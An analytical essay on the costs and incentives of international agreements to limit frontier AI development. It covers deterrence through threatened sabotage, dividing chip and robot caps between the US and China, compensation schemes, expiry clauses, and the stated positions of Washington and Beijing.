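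Higher expected growth makes the prize larger, which also gives the rival more reason to attack and can lead to conflict instead of restraint. Suppose an attack costs the rival 3 and works half the time, and the rival loses as much from the project's success as the first state gains. If the prize is 2, an attack saves the rival 1 on average, so it isn't worth making. If the prize is 10, an attack saves 5, so the threat becomes believable. But a 50 percent chance of being stopped is still far below the 83 percent needed to deter the first state, so it goes ahead and the rival attacks.

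Deterrence would work if the rival could strike repeatedly, because three independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would stop the project 87.5 percent of the time. It would also work if the first state stood to lose more than 10. Either change would probably require a larger attack, with a greater risk of war.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a small cyberattack might stay secret but would probably do limited damage, making it less likely to stop a large project. An attack large enough to cripple American AI would have to hit many sites, and the United States would know who was responsible. Fear of retaliation, possibly nuclear, might then make the threat of such an attack hard to believe.

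A state that is losing the race might still take the risk. Mueller notes that it could accept the destruction of its own AI industry in return for destroying a more valuable one. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, even for a state with a large economic and military advantage. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack, but those who feared that a rival was about to disarm them might attack even if the fear was groundless.

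Katzke and Futerman see theft as another possible response, since a rival that can steal the leader's models can keep up without attacking. If better security prevents theft, the rival has more reason to use force. The leader might avoid an attack by letting the rival believe it could still win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety work.

The threat of sabotage has economic costs even though no government signs away any growth, because states would spend money protecting data centres and building spare capacity. Mueller attributes the opposite idea to Hendrycks and colleagues, that a state could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure a rival. He doubts this would be easy in the United States, where private companies own many separate facilities. Because companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, a successful attack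 could also interrupt services across the economy.

The draft agreement combines inspections with the threat of force. If a country is trying to build superintelligence, other members may respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes on its chips. Members agree in advance not to treat a justified and limited strike as aggression. This could make the threat more believable, but governments would also have to accept a possible attack on their own territory, which some may find harder than accepting the loss of growth.

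### Dividing a cap between countries

Governments that agreed to a cap would also need to agree on how to divide it, and each obvious rule favours somebody. If the United States and China divided a limit on chips by population, China would get about 80 percent. If they divided it according to how many chips each already has, the United States would keep its lead, and China would probably see the agreement as a way to make that lead permanent.

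Part of this argument is reversed for robots, because China already has more of them. The two governments could perhaps trade, each accepting a less favourable rule where it is ahead. They would also need to agree on what counts as a robot. A mixed formula could start from existing stocks and move gradually towards population shares, so that neither country would have to switch off equipment it already owns.

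In a pollution market, the initial division of permits mostly decides who gets paid, because firms can trade them afterwards. This is much less true of AI, because a government would not sell permits for chips or robots at an ordinary price to a rival it feared. The initial division would therefore also influence which country became stronger.

*Plan A* leaves many of these limits undecided. The forum post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that powerful countries would decide case by case which training methods to prohibit. One of the scenario's authors replied that open research, backed by the threat of destroying compute, would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true for safety, but a government cannot estimate the cost of an agreement until it knows what would be prohibited.

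### Compensation and shared benefits

Payments can make an agreement possible even if they do not reduce its total cost. In Gan's game, for example, if the follower alone lost 0.2, the leader could extend the agreement from month 3.6 to about month 14.6 by reimbursing the follower for as long as both countries paused.

Leaders could also offer followers technology. The draft agreement reserves AI chips and chip-making equipment for members, and its preamble promises to preserve access to AI's benefits. Countries with no frontier companies of their own might gain more from that access than they lose from the limits. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that under *Plan A*, companies would publish everything except their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Followers would get the leaders' methods, and the leading companies would lose much of their commercial advantage.

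Shared technology can undermine an agreement if it helps a follower cheat. Giving followers access to finished models on monitored chips carries less of this risk than giving them access to training methods. Similarly, the draft presumes that members may buy chips but requires the council's unanimous approval for sales of chip-making equipment.

Governments could also compensate people and companies at home. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips, or offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites. These owners could keep using the chips remotely. Buying 10 million H100s would cost about $310 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. That is about 2 percent of the $15.8 trillion that AI shareholders lose at once in McCluskey's scenario. Most of that loss is expected profit, so shareholders might oppose a pause even if the government paid in full for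 every chip.

Researchers would be much cheaper to compensate. Paying each of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies $1 million a year to do other work would cost a government $5 billion a year. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

### Expiry dates and conditions

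A short agreement can cost far less than a permanent one. In the earlier example, a two-year pause cost about a fifth as much over 20 years as one that became permanent. An expiry date could also reassure investors and let a government join without having to trust its rival indefinitely.

A known end date gives both countries a reason to prepare for a race. They may stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs for the day the limit ends. The threat of ending cooperation also deters less near that date, since cooperation is about to end anyway. Renewing the limit automatically unless a member objects would weaken this incentive but make the eventual cost harder to predict.

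The draft agreement has no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, and Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once safety researchers have years of successful results and broad agreement about which methods work. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. This requirement protects other members from a sudden race but makes joining a much larger commitment.

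Governments could instead agree on a limit that takes effect only if AI becomes dangerous in a specified way. IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research, beyond which companies would move resources to applications or safety. If there were a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and the resulting delay cost 35 percent of a year's GDP, the expected cost would be about 10 percent of a year's GDP. The savings would depend on inspectors recognising the threshold in time.

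Starting with cheap measures would let governments test an agreement before accepting its full cost. Scher and colleagues would begin with steps such as a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals, followed by notice of large training runs. These steps would slow economic growth very little, but they would also do little to stop superintelligence until stricter limits followed.

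### What Washington and Beijing have said

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. The two governments had agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that did not require them to give up any commercial AI.

In 2026, China's top diplomat told reporters that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. Such an organisation could give governments somewhere to negotiate, but the announcement is weak evidence that China would accept limits, since a country can support cooperation to spread AI more widely.

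In 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. The administration's June order against two Anthropic models limited foreign access to them but did not limit training. A government that restricts foreign access to keep an advantage may be unwilling to limit domestic AI development.

An American president might also be unable to deliver what a negotiator promised. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the next president or Congress would keep the bargain. A narrow demand would help because it would give fewer companies and voters a reason to undo the agreement.
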